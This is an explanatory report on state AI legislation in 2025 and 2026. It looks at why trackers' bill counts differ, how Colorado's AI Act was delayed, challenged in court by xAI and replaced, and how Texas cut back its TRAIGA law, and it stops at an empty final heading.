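# State AI laws outside California and New York in 2025: did regulation stall?

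## What the count of a thousand state AI bills shows

The United States has no general law on artificial intelligence. Congress has legislated on sexual deepfakes (fabricated images or video of real people) but on little else in the field. State legislatures have stepped in, as they did when Congress failed to set a national standard for data privacy. Chelsea Canada follows technology policy at the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), a nonpartisan body that does research for state lawmakers. She told a conference of state technology officials that Congress's inaction was a major reason for the state bills, PYMNTS reported.

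State AI laws mostly address developers, the organisations that build AI systems, and deployers, those that use them in their work, such as an employer that screens applicants with software. A private-sector mandate is a legal duty on either group. AI legislation also includes studies, budget items, rules for government agencies and bans on particular misuses, which are not private-sector mandates.

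Under the Constitution, federal law can override any state AI law, a power called preemption. In May 2025 a House committee proposed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate dropped the moratorium that summer, but the fight over it popularized the count of more than 1,000 state AI bills in a single year.

People who followed those bills closely disagree about their significance. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) saw momentum. Its tracker covers only bills that apply across industries, and that short list had grown every year. Its mid-2025 review noted trouble in Colorado but ended with "no sign of a slowdown any time soon". The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI rules, called 2025 a turning point. Winters and Weiland (2025), in *Debunking The Deregulators*, written for the Consumer Federation of America, added that the momentum was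 not limited to one party. Of the 219 laws they counted, 136 came from states that Donald Trump won in 2024. Those states considered 448 of the 1,065 bills and passed about 30% of them, while the other states passed about 13% of theirs.

Others saw a retreat. In *Colorado's AI Law Is a Cautionary Tale for the Nation*, Adam Thierer described lawmakers scrambling to repair what he considered a rushed mistake, the Colorado AI Act. The state had passed this law on AI used in important decisions about people in 2024, and postponed it in 2025. Other states retreated too. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill, Connecticut's Senate passed one that never reached a vote in the House, and Texas enacted its own AI law only after removing many of the duties on private companies. Dawson, Desouza and colleagues (2025), in *How different states are approaching AI*, found that bills on the Colorado model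 had died in committee in Georgia, Iowa and Maryland. A central aim of such bills is to prevent algorithmic discrimination, in which the use of an AI system results in unlawful unequal treatment of a protected group or an unlawful unequal effect on it. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), a review by a firm that tracks legislation for clients, reported that no algorithmic discrimination bill became law that year.

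Gluck, Do and Rice (2025), in *The State of State AI*, a report for the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum, accepted most of those facts but drew a different conclusion. They argue that lawmakers moved from "sweeping frameworks" to narrower rules that mostly require disclosure. Bills on high-risk AI made up about 11% of the 210 they followed. Of these high-risk bills, only five got beyond one chamber, and 19 never moved past introduction. Chatbot bills did much better, with seven passing at least one chamber and five passing both. No chatbot bill had become law in 2024. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News in June 2026, described the same pattern, with legislators stepping back from wide-ranging bills and returning with targeted ones.

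The argument that states retreated from regulating AI and the argument that they turned to a different kind of regulation thus rest on the same defeats. The two sides disagree about whether the narrow laws are what was left after the real regulation failed or a form of regulation that legislatures can pass. The totals vary a good deal and do not settle that question.

### Why the trackers disagree

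MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* reports the largest figure, 1,208 bills. The firm's clients have many reasons to care about AI, so it includes bills on study committees, budget items, self-driving vehicles and facial recognition, as well as "right to compute" bills that limit regulation. Gluck and colleagues focused on bills that could create compliance work for companies. They left out bills on criminal law, elections, housing and workforce training, and those that mention AI only in passing.

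| Tracker | What it counted | Cut-off | Bills | Laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCSL, via PYMNTS | AI-related state legislation | Autumn 2025 | about 1,000 | about 100 |
| MultiState | AI-related bills, broadly defined | End of 2025 | 1,208 | 144 |
| Future of Privacy Forum (Gluck and colleagues) | Bills that could affect private-sector AI | September 2025 | 210 | 20, of which 9 still awaited executive action |
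| Transparency Coalition | State AI bills | Late October 2025 | nearly 600 | 73 |
| Consumer Federation of America (Winters and Weiland) | All AI bills active in 2025, from a Vanderbilt University database | August 11, 2025 | 1,065 | 219 |

The Future of Privacy Forum's count of 20 bills includes nine that had passed both chambers but had not yet been signed, eight from California and one from New York. Three of the California bills, SB 7, SB 11 and AB 1064, are missing from MultiState's November list of new private-sector mandates. The firm count is the 11 bills that governors had signed, ten of which came from states other than California and New York.

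The counts differ partly because they cover different periods. NCSL (2025) counted about 550 bills by mid-May, when it came out against the moratorium, and roughly 1,000 by autumn. The ACLU (2026) and Brown University analysed 1,804 bills, but these date from 2023 to mid-April 2025 and include bills in Congress.

Definitions affect the counts more than timing does. In August 2025 MultiState and the Vanderbilt database held almost the same number of bills, 1,080 and 1,065. But RILA, a retail trade association that called the impact of all this activity modest, cited a MultiState figure of 118 laws, while Vanderbilt counted 219. The gap is wider for deepfakes. MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* reported 301 deepfake bills and 68 laws that summer. Dawson and colleagues, whose data stop on June 27, counted 53 bills on intimate imagery and child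 abuse material, none of them signed, and a few weeks' difference in timing cannot explain that gap.

Even within one collection of bills, the results depend on how the bills are sorted. NCSL's *AI Legislation Trends Across the States* (2025) tagged 475 of its bills as dealing with private-sector use, the largest topic by far, and 251 as dealing with government. A bill can carry several tags, so the topic counts add up to more than 2,200. When Gluck and colleagues sorted NCSL's 1,033 bills into shares that do not overlap, private-sector use fell to about a tenth. They also found that 295 of the bills, or 30%, would put obligations on industry. The University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* used its own set of over 1,000 bills and found that public-sector governance was the most common theme, with 223.

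So comparing pass rates from different trackers reveals little. It is more informative to follow a single tracker over time, and MultiState is the most useful for this because it published totals for two full years.

### From 1,208 bills to 16 laws

MultiState counted 634 bills and 99 laws in 2024, then 1,208 bills and 144 laws in 2025. Bills rose by about 91% and laws by about 45%, so the share of bills that became law fell from about 16% to about 12%.

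The falling share of AI bills that became law is weak evidence of a retreat. MultiState attributed the low rate partly to disagreement within legislatures and pushback from industry, but it also estimates that fewer than 15% of state bills on any subject become law on average, so 12% is not unusual. The firm's counting method also lowers the rate slightly, because New York often needs two companion bills to make one law, and MultiState counts both as introductions but only one as an enactment. The number of AI laws enacted grew, but more slowly than the number of bills introduced, as one would expect when a subject becomes popular.

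The content of the 144 laws is more informative than their number. Of these laws, 67 address deepfakes, 22 bind only government bodies, and 27 contain no mandate, such as those that set up a task force or allow tests of autonomous vehicles. The remaining 28, about a fifth, impose mandates on the private sector.

The figure is smaller still for the states outside California and New York. MultiState named each law in its November list, when it counted 26 with private-sector mandates. California has eight of these and New York two. The other 16 come from 11 states: four from Texas, two each from Nevada and Utah, and one each from Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Maryland, Nebraska, New Hampshire, New Mexico and Oregon.

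MultiState classed only two of the 16 as broad. One is Texas HB 149, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), in its reduced form. The other is Utah SB 332, which moves the expiry date of a 2024 statute to July 2027 and so extends an existing duty on some professionals to tell consumers when they are dealing with AI.

The remaining 14 are narrow, and nine of them concern health care. Illinois HB 1806, among the more detailed, allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy in the state, including therapy by internet-based AI. A licensed therapist may use AI for supporting tasks but may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own, talk to clients as a therapist would, or detect their emotions. The statute targets one profession, but Gluck and colleagues pointed out that its ban on unlicensed AI therapy may require developers of general-purpose models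 to build safeguards against that use.

Utah's HB 452 instead permits mental-health chatbots and regulates the companies that supply them. A supplier must tell users that they are talking to a machine. It may not sell or share their identifiable health information, and it may not promote a product in conversation without labelling the advertisement. A supplier that keeps certain safety policies gains an affirmative defence, which it can use to defeat a claim against it.

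Several of the other laws keep a person in charge of certain decisions. Nebraska LB 77 bars health insurers' reviewers from denying or delaying care based solely on an algorithm. Nevada AB 325 bars utilities from letting AI make the final decision to cut service in an emergency. Others require disclosure. Maine LD 1727, for example, requires businesses to disclose a chatbot when a reasonable consumer might mistake it for a human.

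A law that covers few organizations or uses can still impose heavy duties. Maryland HB 820 covers only health insurers, pharmacy benefit managers and the firms that review claims for them, but it requires that their AI tools be applied fairly, not discriminate unlawfully, and undergo performance reviews and audits. The broad frameworks would have imposed similar duties on everyone. Oregon HB 2748, by contrast, only bars nonhuman entities from using a nurse's title.

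MultiState's list is not the only defensible one. Gluck and colleagues recorded ten laws as signed outside California and New York, and only six of them are among MultiState's 16. One of the other four is Connecticut SB 1295, which amends the state's data privacy law to require companies to assess the impact of automated decision-making and to give consumers rights to access and review such decisions. If Connecticut had put these provisions in a stand-alone AI statute, 2025 would have had a clearer example of a broad law that passed. Gluck and colleagues concluded that high-risk rules did pass that year, but only as amendments to existing law.

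### The number in the argument over preemption

Few people who quoted the figure of a thousand bills had examined them. A week after the moratorium failed, the law firm Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Out, State AI Regulation Gold Rush In* (2025) called the bills a "legislative tsunami" that the moratorium would have stopped. Supporters of preemption used the figure as proof of a patchwork, meaning state rules so varied that no company could follow them all. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, spoke of fifty states going in fifty directions and cited 1,200 bills.

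Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, checked the claim of a thousand state AI bills during the moratorium fight. About 40% of the bills did not seem to be about AI. Of those that were, about 90% put no specific requirement on AI developers, and some helped the industry. By those proportions, a thousand bills would include about 600 about AI and about 60 with specific requirements for developers. Fewer would become law, since Adler estimated that about 80% of state bills fail. Adler would have been surprised if more than about 40 bills a year mattered for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems.

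Adler looked at developers, especially frontier developers, so the estimate does not cover the hospitals, insurers and employers that most of the narrow laws address. But people with other interests reached similar conclusions. Winters and Weiland quoted Dean Ball, an official in Trump's Office of Science and Technology Policy, as saying that only a few dozen of the bills were substantive regulation. They also cited IAPP's tracker, which listed 56 general private-sector bills in July 2025, six of which had passed.

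The fullest answer to Sacks came from the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank with no obvious stake in the technology industry. In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, Hayden (2026) reviewed 276 AI-related laws that states enacted from 2023 to 2025 and found that 33 of them (12%) had rules specific to developers or deployers. Hayden thought the laws showed that states had much the same worries about children, deception and human control of important decisions, and that Congress could use the laws as a model.

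That reply addresses the bill count better than it addresses the patchwork. States that share a worry can still write incompatible definitions, and companies have to comply with those definitions. Thirty-three laws could conflict more than a thousand, so neither total shows how serious the conflicts are. Adler used a better test, which was to ask critics to name the contradictions they believed existed between state laws.

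Hayden's figures also stop at the end of 2025, while Sacks was talking about bills from 2026. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026), a January think-tank post, granted that the vast majority of the 2025 bills were harmless but found that this was no longer true. It said there were now too many substantive bills for one person to follow, with several rival approaches to each topic. The R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* dropped volume as its main complaint and objected instead to bad ideas spreading from state to state. By December, Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, was relaying the technology industry's concern that requirements were becoming more fragmented.

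The MultiState series supports a modest claim of momentum. Under one firm's definition, legislators introduced nearly twice as many AI bills in 2025 as in 2024 and enacted almost 50% more laws. It is harder to say whether duties on private companies grew at the same pace. Hayden counted 33 mandates over three years and MultiState counted 26 for 2025 alone, but they must have used different criteria, because Hayden's laws came from 12 states and MultiState's from 13. Subtracting one count from the other, which would leave only seven mandates for 2023 and 2024 together, therefore can't show how steeply the number rose.

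A total also doesn't show whether laws expand or limit regulation. Gluck and colleagues' list of 2025 AI laws includes Utah SB 226, which narrowed an earlier disclosure duty to high-risk conversations, and Montana SB 212, which restricts the state's power to regulate computing. The total doesn't reflect how much each law does, either. Colorado's AI Act, the most far-reaching state AI law of its time, added one to the 2024 total, the same as a law creating a study committee would have. Its postponement did not reduce the 2025 total.

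## Colorado's AI Act: delayed in 2025, replaced in 2026

The Colorado AI Act applied to "high-risk" systems, which the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined as those that make a consequential decision or are a substantial factor in making one. A consequential decision was one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on a person's access to, or the cost or terms of, education, employment, lending and other financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. An AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted in the decision and could alter the result, so having an employee approve the software's recommendation did not by itself exempt a company.

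### How the 2024 act would have worked

Suppose a Colorado resident applies for a loan from an online lender with 200 employees. The lender uses another company's software to score applications and refuses people with low scores. Under the act, the software company is the developer and the lender is the deployer. A bank might have found it easier to comply, because the act treated banks and credit unions as compliant if their regulators already imposed equivalent rules on high-risk AI, including regular audits for discrimination.

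Both companies would have had to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, which the act defined to include unlawful effects as well as unlawful treatment. If the software relied on ZIP codes and so rejected far more Black applicants than white applicants with similar finances, the lender could have breached its duty without anyone intending to discriminate. The disparity alone would not have proved a breach, since the effect had to be unlawful and the lender might have taken reasonable care to prevent it. A company that met the act's other requirements would have been presumed to have used reasonable care, though the attorney general could have rebutted that presumption.

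The Act also required the software company to tell the lender what kinds of data it had used for training, how it had tested for discrimination, and what limitations it knew of. The lender had to run a risk management programme that was reasonable in light of a recognized standard, such as the framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It had to complete an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of any substantial modification. It also had to conduct a separate annual review to check that the software was not causing discrimination. If it found discrimination, it had 90 days to notify the attorney general. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from the programme and the assessments if they met certain conditions, including not training the system on their own data.

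The lender would have had to notify the applicant before the decision and explain a refusal afterward, giving the principal reasons, the software's contribution, and the type and sources of the data. The applicant could then have corrected wrong data and appealed, with human review where technically feasible. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, so the applicant could not sue under it. The act gave violators no fixed period to cure a violation, but a lender had a defence if it found and cured the violation itself, for example through internal review, and otherwise followed a recognized risk framework.

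Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on May 17, 2024, and published his reservations with it. He worried about the burden on the technology industry and objected that the act regulated results regardless of intent, while discrimination law, he said, generally targets intentional conduct. He asked legislators to reconsider before the act took effect on February 1, 2026. His objection to regulating results overlooked the word "unlawful" in the act's definition of algorithmic discrimination, which limited the term to effects that other laws already prohibited. The act added a duty to look for those effects in advance, and most of the compliance costs came from that duty.

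### Four bills and one new date

Late in the 2025 regular session, Senator Robert Rodriguez, the act's sponsor, introduced SB 25-318, which would have dropped the duty of reasonable care and exempted more small companies. The bill won little support from industry or consumer groups, and Rodriguez asked a committee to kill it on May 5. That same day, Polis and the attorney general, Phil Weiser, signed a letter asking for the act to be delayed. Rocky Mountain Voice, a local outlet critical of Weiser, later cited the letter as evidence that the official responsible for enforcing the act had long doubted it. A late attempt to add a delay to another bill also failed.

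Polis called legislators back in August to close a budget gap. He put the AI act on the agenda partly because of its cost to state and local governments, which would count as deployers when they used AI to decide who received essential services.

Legislators filed four rival bills. Rodriguez's SB25B-004 would have replaced much of the act with disclosure duties and made developers share liability with deployers. A bipartisan House bill, which technology companies preferred, relied mainly on existing consumer protection and civil rights law. Two Republican bills would have cut back or delayed the act.

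The hardest question was who should be liable when a system discriminates. In the loan example, the lender makes the decision but may be unable to inspect the model, while the software company knows the model but does not control how the lender uses it. Businesses that buy AI wanted developers to share the liability, and developers resisted liability for their customers' decisions. Consumer and labour groups wanted to keep an enforceable protection against discrimination. The sponsors announced a compromise late in the session, but it collapsed within about a day after large technology companies objected to its liability terms. Rodriguez then removed everything from SB25B-004 except a new start date, which delayed the act from February 1 to June 30, 2026 and left every duty in place.

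Delay was the only change that did not require the parties to agree on liability. It also let supporters keep their text and gave opponents another regular session to change it.

Legislators in other states introduced about a dozen bills similar to Colorado's act in 2025 and enacted none. Virginia came closest with HB 2094, which was narrower than Colorado's act because it applied only when an AI output was the principal basis for a decision. Colorado's critics were asking for this kind of concession, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed the bill in March, arguing that it would burden smaller companies and that existing laws already protected consumers. Texas enacted a law, but only after its legislators replaced Colorado's approach to discrimination with a test of intent.

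### The xAI lawsuit

On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the Colorado AI Act. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026), xAI mainly argued that the rules on algorithmic discrimination would violate the First Amendment by forcing developers to rework their models' outputs to fit viewpoints the state preferred. The company also claimed that the law violated due process and equal protection, and exceeded the limits on a state's power to burden interstate commerce.

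The US Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. It was the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law under the president's December 2025 executive order. Harmeet Dhillon, a senior department official, objected that the act made exceptions for discrimination for "good purposes", Rocky Mountain Voice reported. The act did exclude the use of AI solely to expand a pool of applicants or customers to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. That would have let the lender use AI to seek out applicants in neighbourhoods it had neglected, but the exclusion did not cover deciding which applicants got a loan.

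No court has ruled on these arguments. The parties agreed to pause the case, and a magistrate judge approved the pause on April 27. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) bars Weiser from starting an investigation or enforcement action over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on a motion for a preliminary injunction, which xAI has not yet filed. The order applies to the 2024 act and to any replacement enacted in the 2026 legislative session.

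Lawyers and reporters differed over whom the enforcement pause covers. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* described an agreement not to enforce the act against xAI. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that the whole law was paused. The order's wording supports Bloomberg Government's reading, because it bars enforcement over "alleged violations" without limiting them to xAI's.

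### What SB 26-189 kept and removed

Polis signed the replacement on May 14. The lawsuit may have added pressure, but legislators had been trying to revise the act since 2024, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. The new framework grew out of a draft by Polis's AI Policy Working Group. Boudjalis's *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act* described the draft as a shift from prescriptive governance to disclosure. Rodriguez sponsored both laws.

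The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* regulates "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a consequential decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor and affect the outcome. The old act required only that the output could alter the outcome.

| Subject | Colorado AI Act | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | No separate duty; existing discrimination law applies |
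| Assessments | Risk programme, impact assessments and annual discrimination review | None; companies must keep compliance records for three years |
| Notice before a decision | Normally direct to the consumer, with a description of the system and its purpose | A prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation after an adverse decision | Principal reasons, the system's contribution, and data types and sources | Within 30 days, the decision and the system's role; further details on request |
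| Correction of data | Opportunity to correct wrong personal data | Instructions for correcting wrong personal data, but not scores or predictions |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, to the extent commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |
| Period to cure violations | No fixed period; a defence for companies that find and cure their own violations | 60 days if the attorney general considers a cure possible, with exceptions for knowing or repeated violations; expires in 2030 |

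Under the new law, the online lender can post its notice beside the application form. After refusing a loan, it has 30 days to describe the decision, explain the software's role and tell the applicant about the rights to correction and review. The statute does not require the lender to give reasons, but federal credit law does, so the loan applicant still learns why the lender refused. SB 26-189 lets the lender send a single notice if it meets both sets of requirements. A job applicant, whom the federal credit rule does not protect, may learn only what part software played in the decision.

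If the lender's file shows the wrong income, the applicant can have the figure corrected but cannot demand a different score. The applicant can also ask for human review, which the new law defines more carefully than the old one did. The reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision, must consider the relevant evidence available, and must not default to the software's output. But the lender may refuse a review that is not commercially reasonable, so it can now refuse because of cost. The old act allowed refusal when human review was technically infeasible or an appeal would not serve the consumer's interest.

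The biggest difference is that neither the lender nor the software company has to look for signs that ZIP codes are keeping Black applicants out. If someone discovers the pattern anyway, existing discrimination law applies, and each company is responsible in proportion to its fault. The software company is liable only if the lender used the product as the software company intended or agreed to. Neither company can generally use a contract to shift the cost of its own discrimination onto the other. These provisions address the dispute that caused the 2025 compromise to fail, but they do not impose the broad joint liability that developers had opposed.

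The new law is broader than the old one in some respects. It drops legal services and exempts most decisions by health care providers and health insurers, but it also drops the exemption for small deployers. As Zweifel-Keegan (2026) pointed out in *A view from DC*, a column for the IAPP, it applies to organizations of any size, including nonprofits. It can also apply when technology merely assists human decision-making, whereas California's new rules apply only when technology substantially replaces it.

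### Whether anyone can enforce it

The new duties begin on January 1, 2027, but some coverage missed the change. Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Law Takes Effect June 30* (2026) said on June 8 that the country's first real AI enforcement deadline was 22 days away, although Polis had signed the replacement more than three weeks earlier. The drafting may have contributed to the mistake, because most of SB 26-189, including the section that repeals the old act, takes effect only in January. But the court order had already ruled out enforcement on June 30. In July, Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) reported that a federal proposal still cited the Colorado law that legislators had voted to repeal.

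SB 26-189 requires the attorney general to adopt rules by January 1. Weiser's office filed a draft on August 11. According to Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, the draft set detailed standards for what counts as material influence, what companies must disclose after an adverse decision, and what makes human review meaningful. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page listed a revised version as due by September 23, but the interim draft is dated October 6.

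Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that business groups asked for more time at the public hearing on October 26. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, requested at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the duties they impose. Weiser's office had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw objected that such a statement would not bind future enforcement decisions, which matters in practice because Weiser's last term ends in January 2027.

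The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group, called the draft a positive step but testified that many of the rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility for harm.

It is unclear whether Weiser's office had adopted final rules by early December. On November 20, Zweifel-Keegan still gave January 1 as the law's start date. Once the rules are final, xAI has 28 days to ask for an injunction. If the office adopts them on the last permitted day, xAI could wait until January 29 to ask, and the court would then need time to decide. Unless the court changes its order, the law will therefore take effect while Weiser's office cannot enforce it. The order also permanently bars the office from penalizing violations from that period. Consumers cannot sue under SB 26-189, though they can still sue under older discrimination laws.

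Even without the lawsuit, the state did not plan a large enforcement effort. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming the work would need less than half of one full-time employee.

### Was it a retreat?

EPIC says the rewrite removed important safety and testing requirements, and the first two rows of the table support this. Deployers no longer have to assess their systems or review them for discrimination, and developers no longer have to document how they tested for it. The new rights help people who already know about a bad decision, but are much less likely to reveal a pattern across thousands of decisions, which an individual applicant cannot see.

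PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) took the opposite view, arguing that the new law shifts its focus from the technology to real-world outcomes. That is true of the consumer rights, most of which apply after an adverse outcome, but it is a poor description of the change as a whole. Colorado removed the duty to guard against discrimination, which is also a real-world outcome. "Refined" fits the definition of human review and the division of liability better than it fits the law's treatment of discrimination. The title of the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) is a more accurate summary.

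In the 2025 special session, SB25B-004 delayed the act without changing its duties, so those who have said the act survived an effort to gut it are right about that session. But Polis signed the act's replacement less than nine months later, and the court order kept the state from enforcing the old duties against any lender. Rodriguez, the act's sponsor, had already proposed dropping the duty of care in a May 2025 bill, before the special session and the xAI suit.

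Colorado's 2026 law is a retreat from the 2024 act because it drops that act's main tool for preventing discrimination. But it still adds to the rules companies had to follow in 2025, when no Colorado lender had a duty under either law to disclose its use of AI or to offer a refused applicant a human review.

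## Texas's AI law: what was cut and what was enacted

Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative in Texas, filed HB 1709, the first version of TRAIGA, on December 23, 2024. The bill was much like Colorado's. Capriglione had studied AI policy in an informal group with James Maroney, the Democratic senator behind Connecticut's failed bill. But he wanted to give other Republican states a model of their own, according to MultiState's *Scaled Back AI Governance Bill Sent to Texas Governor* (2025).

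Capriglione's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, as filed, covered high-risk systems used in consequential decisions, as Colorado's act did. It listed more types of decisions than Colorado's, including parole, utility services and voting. But its threshold was higher, because the AI output had to be likely to alter the outcome and had to weigh more than any other factor. Small businesses were exempt.

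The main duties also resembled Colorado's: reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, developer reports to deployers, and yearly assessments by deployers. Deployers would have had to suspend a system if they learned that it broke the rules. Before dealing with a covered system, consumers would have learned which factors it used, and they could have appealed decisions that harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

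The Bloomberg Government opinion piece *Overbroad Texas AI Bill Threatens Innovation and Economic Growth* (2025) called these the strictest state restrictions on AI yet proposed and compared them to the European Union's AI Act. Technology companies and free-market groups pushed back aggressively, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Revised version of Texas TRAIGA passes House, heads to Senate* (2025). Capriglione abandoned the bill and filed a replacement, HB 149, on March 14, 2025. FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *HB 1709*, lists no action on the original after its filing, so Texas legislators never voted on the high-risk framework.

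The replacement passed the House by 146 to 3 in April and the Senate by 31 to 0 in May. The House then accepted the Senate's amendments by 121 to 17.

### The two versions compared

| Subject | HB 1709 as filed | HB 149 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Small businesses | Exempt | Covered |
| Discrimination | Reasonable care against foreseeable risks | Ban on AI intended to discriminate unlawfully |
| Advance paperwork | Developer reports, risk policies and yearly impact assessments | None |
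| Notice to consumers | From developers and deployers of high-risk systems | From government agencies and health care providers |
| Appeal and explanation | For certain harmful decisions | None |
| Manipulation | Ban on deceptive techniques whose aim or effect is to distort behaviour and cause significant harm | Ban on AI that intentionally aims to encourage self-harm, harm to others or crime |
| Social scoring | Banned for everyone | Banned for government, if it leads to certain harms |
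| Unlawful sexual images | Ban on AI capable of producing them | Ban on AI made or distributed solely to produce them |
| Grounds for demanding information | Reasonable cause to suspect a violation | A complaint through the attorney general's website |
| Time to cure a violation | 30 days | 60 days |
| Penalty for a curable violation left uncured | $50,000 to $100,000; $80,000 to $200,000 for a prohibited use | $10,000 to $12,000 |
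| Penalty for an incurable violation | $80,000 to $200,000 | $80,000 to $200,000 |
| State AI council | Could adopt rules | Advisory only |
| Local rules | Override of rules on high-risk AI | Override of rules on any use of AI |

Most of the changes favour companies, but the enacted law drops the small-business exemption and makes it easier for the attorney general to open an investigation. It also overrides local rules more broadly, even though the state's own requirements were reduced. MultiState noted that Philadelphia and Minneapolis had banned rent-setting algorithms. The Texas law would probably override a similar ban by a Texas city.

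### What the enacted law requires

The Transparency Coalition described HB 149, as refiled, as largely limited to government AI. That fits the rules on social scoring and most of the disclosure duties, but several bans in the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025) also apply to private companies. No one may develop or deploy AI with the aim of encouraging suicide, violence or crime, with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, or with the "sole intent" of impairing a person's rights under the US Constitution. The word "sole" makes the last ban hard to break, because a company could point to any other purpose, such as profit.

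Government agencies must tell people when they are interacting with AI, even if it is obvious, but can do so through a link to a web page. Health care providers must tell patients about AI used in their care by the date of first treatment, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. Other businesses have no such duty under the act.

Insurers are exempt from the discrimination ban when insurance law already covers their conduct, and so are the developers who supply them. A federally insured bank complies with the ban if it obeys all banking laws.

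### A hiring tool under the intent standard

Suppose an employer buys software that ranks job applicants. The software was trained on past hiring records and rejects women far more often than men with similar experience, although neither the employer nor the vendor intended this. Under a duty of care like Colorado's, the state would ask whether the companies had taken reasonable steps to find and prevent the problem. Under TRAIGA, the state would have to show that they intended to discriminate, and a disparate impact alone does not prove intent.

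An investigator would therefore have to show that the developer built the tool, or the employer used it, to discriminate unlawfully against women. The evidence might be an instruction to lower women's scores, or messages showing that managers kept the tool because it screened women out. The rejection rates could support such evidence, but under the act they are not sufficient by themselves.

The act does not specify whether an employer who discovers the disparity and keeps using the tool has the necessary intent. An employer who never checks avoids that question. To offset this incentive not to check, the act protects companies that discover violations through testing, but it does not require testing.

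A rejected job applicant may not be able to start an investigation, because the complaint page is for consumers and the act's definition of a consumer excludes anyone acting in an employment context. HB 1709 had the same definition, so its duty of care might not have protected job applicants either, although it listed employment among the decisions it covered. The applicant could still sue under federal employment law, which can prohibit unjustified disparities without proof of intent.

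### From complaint to penalty

Only the attorney general can sue under TRAIGA. If someone complains through the attorney general's website, the office can issue a civil investigative demand, which orders a company to hand over information before any lawsuit. Ferraro and Saber (2025), in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*, pointed out that a single unsworn complaint is enough. In their example, a Texan complains that a chatbot censors users in violation of the First Amendment, and the attorney general sends demands to the Texas company that offers the chatbot and the out-of-state company that developed it. The complaint would probably fail, because the First Amendment restrains governments and not private companies, but both companies would still have to deal with the demands.

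Under TRAIGA, the attorney general can ask a company for information about an AI system only after someone complains. The law lists the system's purpose, the kinds of data that went into it, its performance, its known limitations and how the company monitors it, but not an analysis of discrimination risks. HB 1709 would have required deployers to include much of the listed information in their yearly assessments.

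If the attorney general finds a violation, the company has 60 days to fix it, document the fix and make any policy changes needed to prevent a repeat. A company that does all this cannot be sued over that violation. A company that continues the violation faces up to $40,000 a day on top of the penalties in the table. A state licensing agency can also fine a licence holder up to $100,000 or revoke the licence, but only after a finding of violation and a recommendation from the attorney general.

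A company is not liable when someone else misuses its system. It also has a defence if it discovers its own violation through user feedback or testing, or by following state agency guidelines. Discovery through internal review counts if the company substantially complies with a recognized risk framework. Under the text, complying with a framework is a defence only if the company also finds the violation, though Ferraro and Saber treated compliance as a defence in itself. Another clause presumes that companies used the "reasonable care" required by the chapter, but the chapter no longer contains a duty of care. The clause appears to be left over from HB 1709.

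The act also creates a sandbox, a programme in which companies can test AI for up to 36 months, or longer for good cause, without licences that Texas law would otherwise require. Participants need approval from the Department of Information Resources and any agency that regulates their field, and must report quarterly. Ferraro and Saber called the protection shallow because the state cannot waive TRAIGA's own bans. But those bans are narrow, and the licensing exemption could matter more to a company testing AI in health care or finance.

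### Abbott's signing statement

Governor Greg Abbott signed HB 149 on June 22, 2025, while Congress was still debating the moratorium. He wrote that he was signing it because the final form of federal law was unclear. He told executive agencies to make sure Texas did not lose federal funds if Congress barred states from enforcing AI rules.

The Senate dropped the moratorium soon afterward, so Congress never created the situation Abbott had described. His instruction also had limited reach, because Texans elect the attorney general separately and the governor does not direct that office.

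Funding was a more immediate constraint. The act excuses state agencies from duties that the legislature does not fund, and it provides no funding itself. The Legislative Budget Board's *Fiscal Note, 89th Legislative Regular Session* (2025) estimated the cost at about $25 million over two years. The attorney general's office said it needed 12 more employees and $4 million a year for outside experts, far more than Colorado budgeted to enforce its 2026 law.

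### The first year in force

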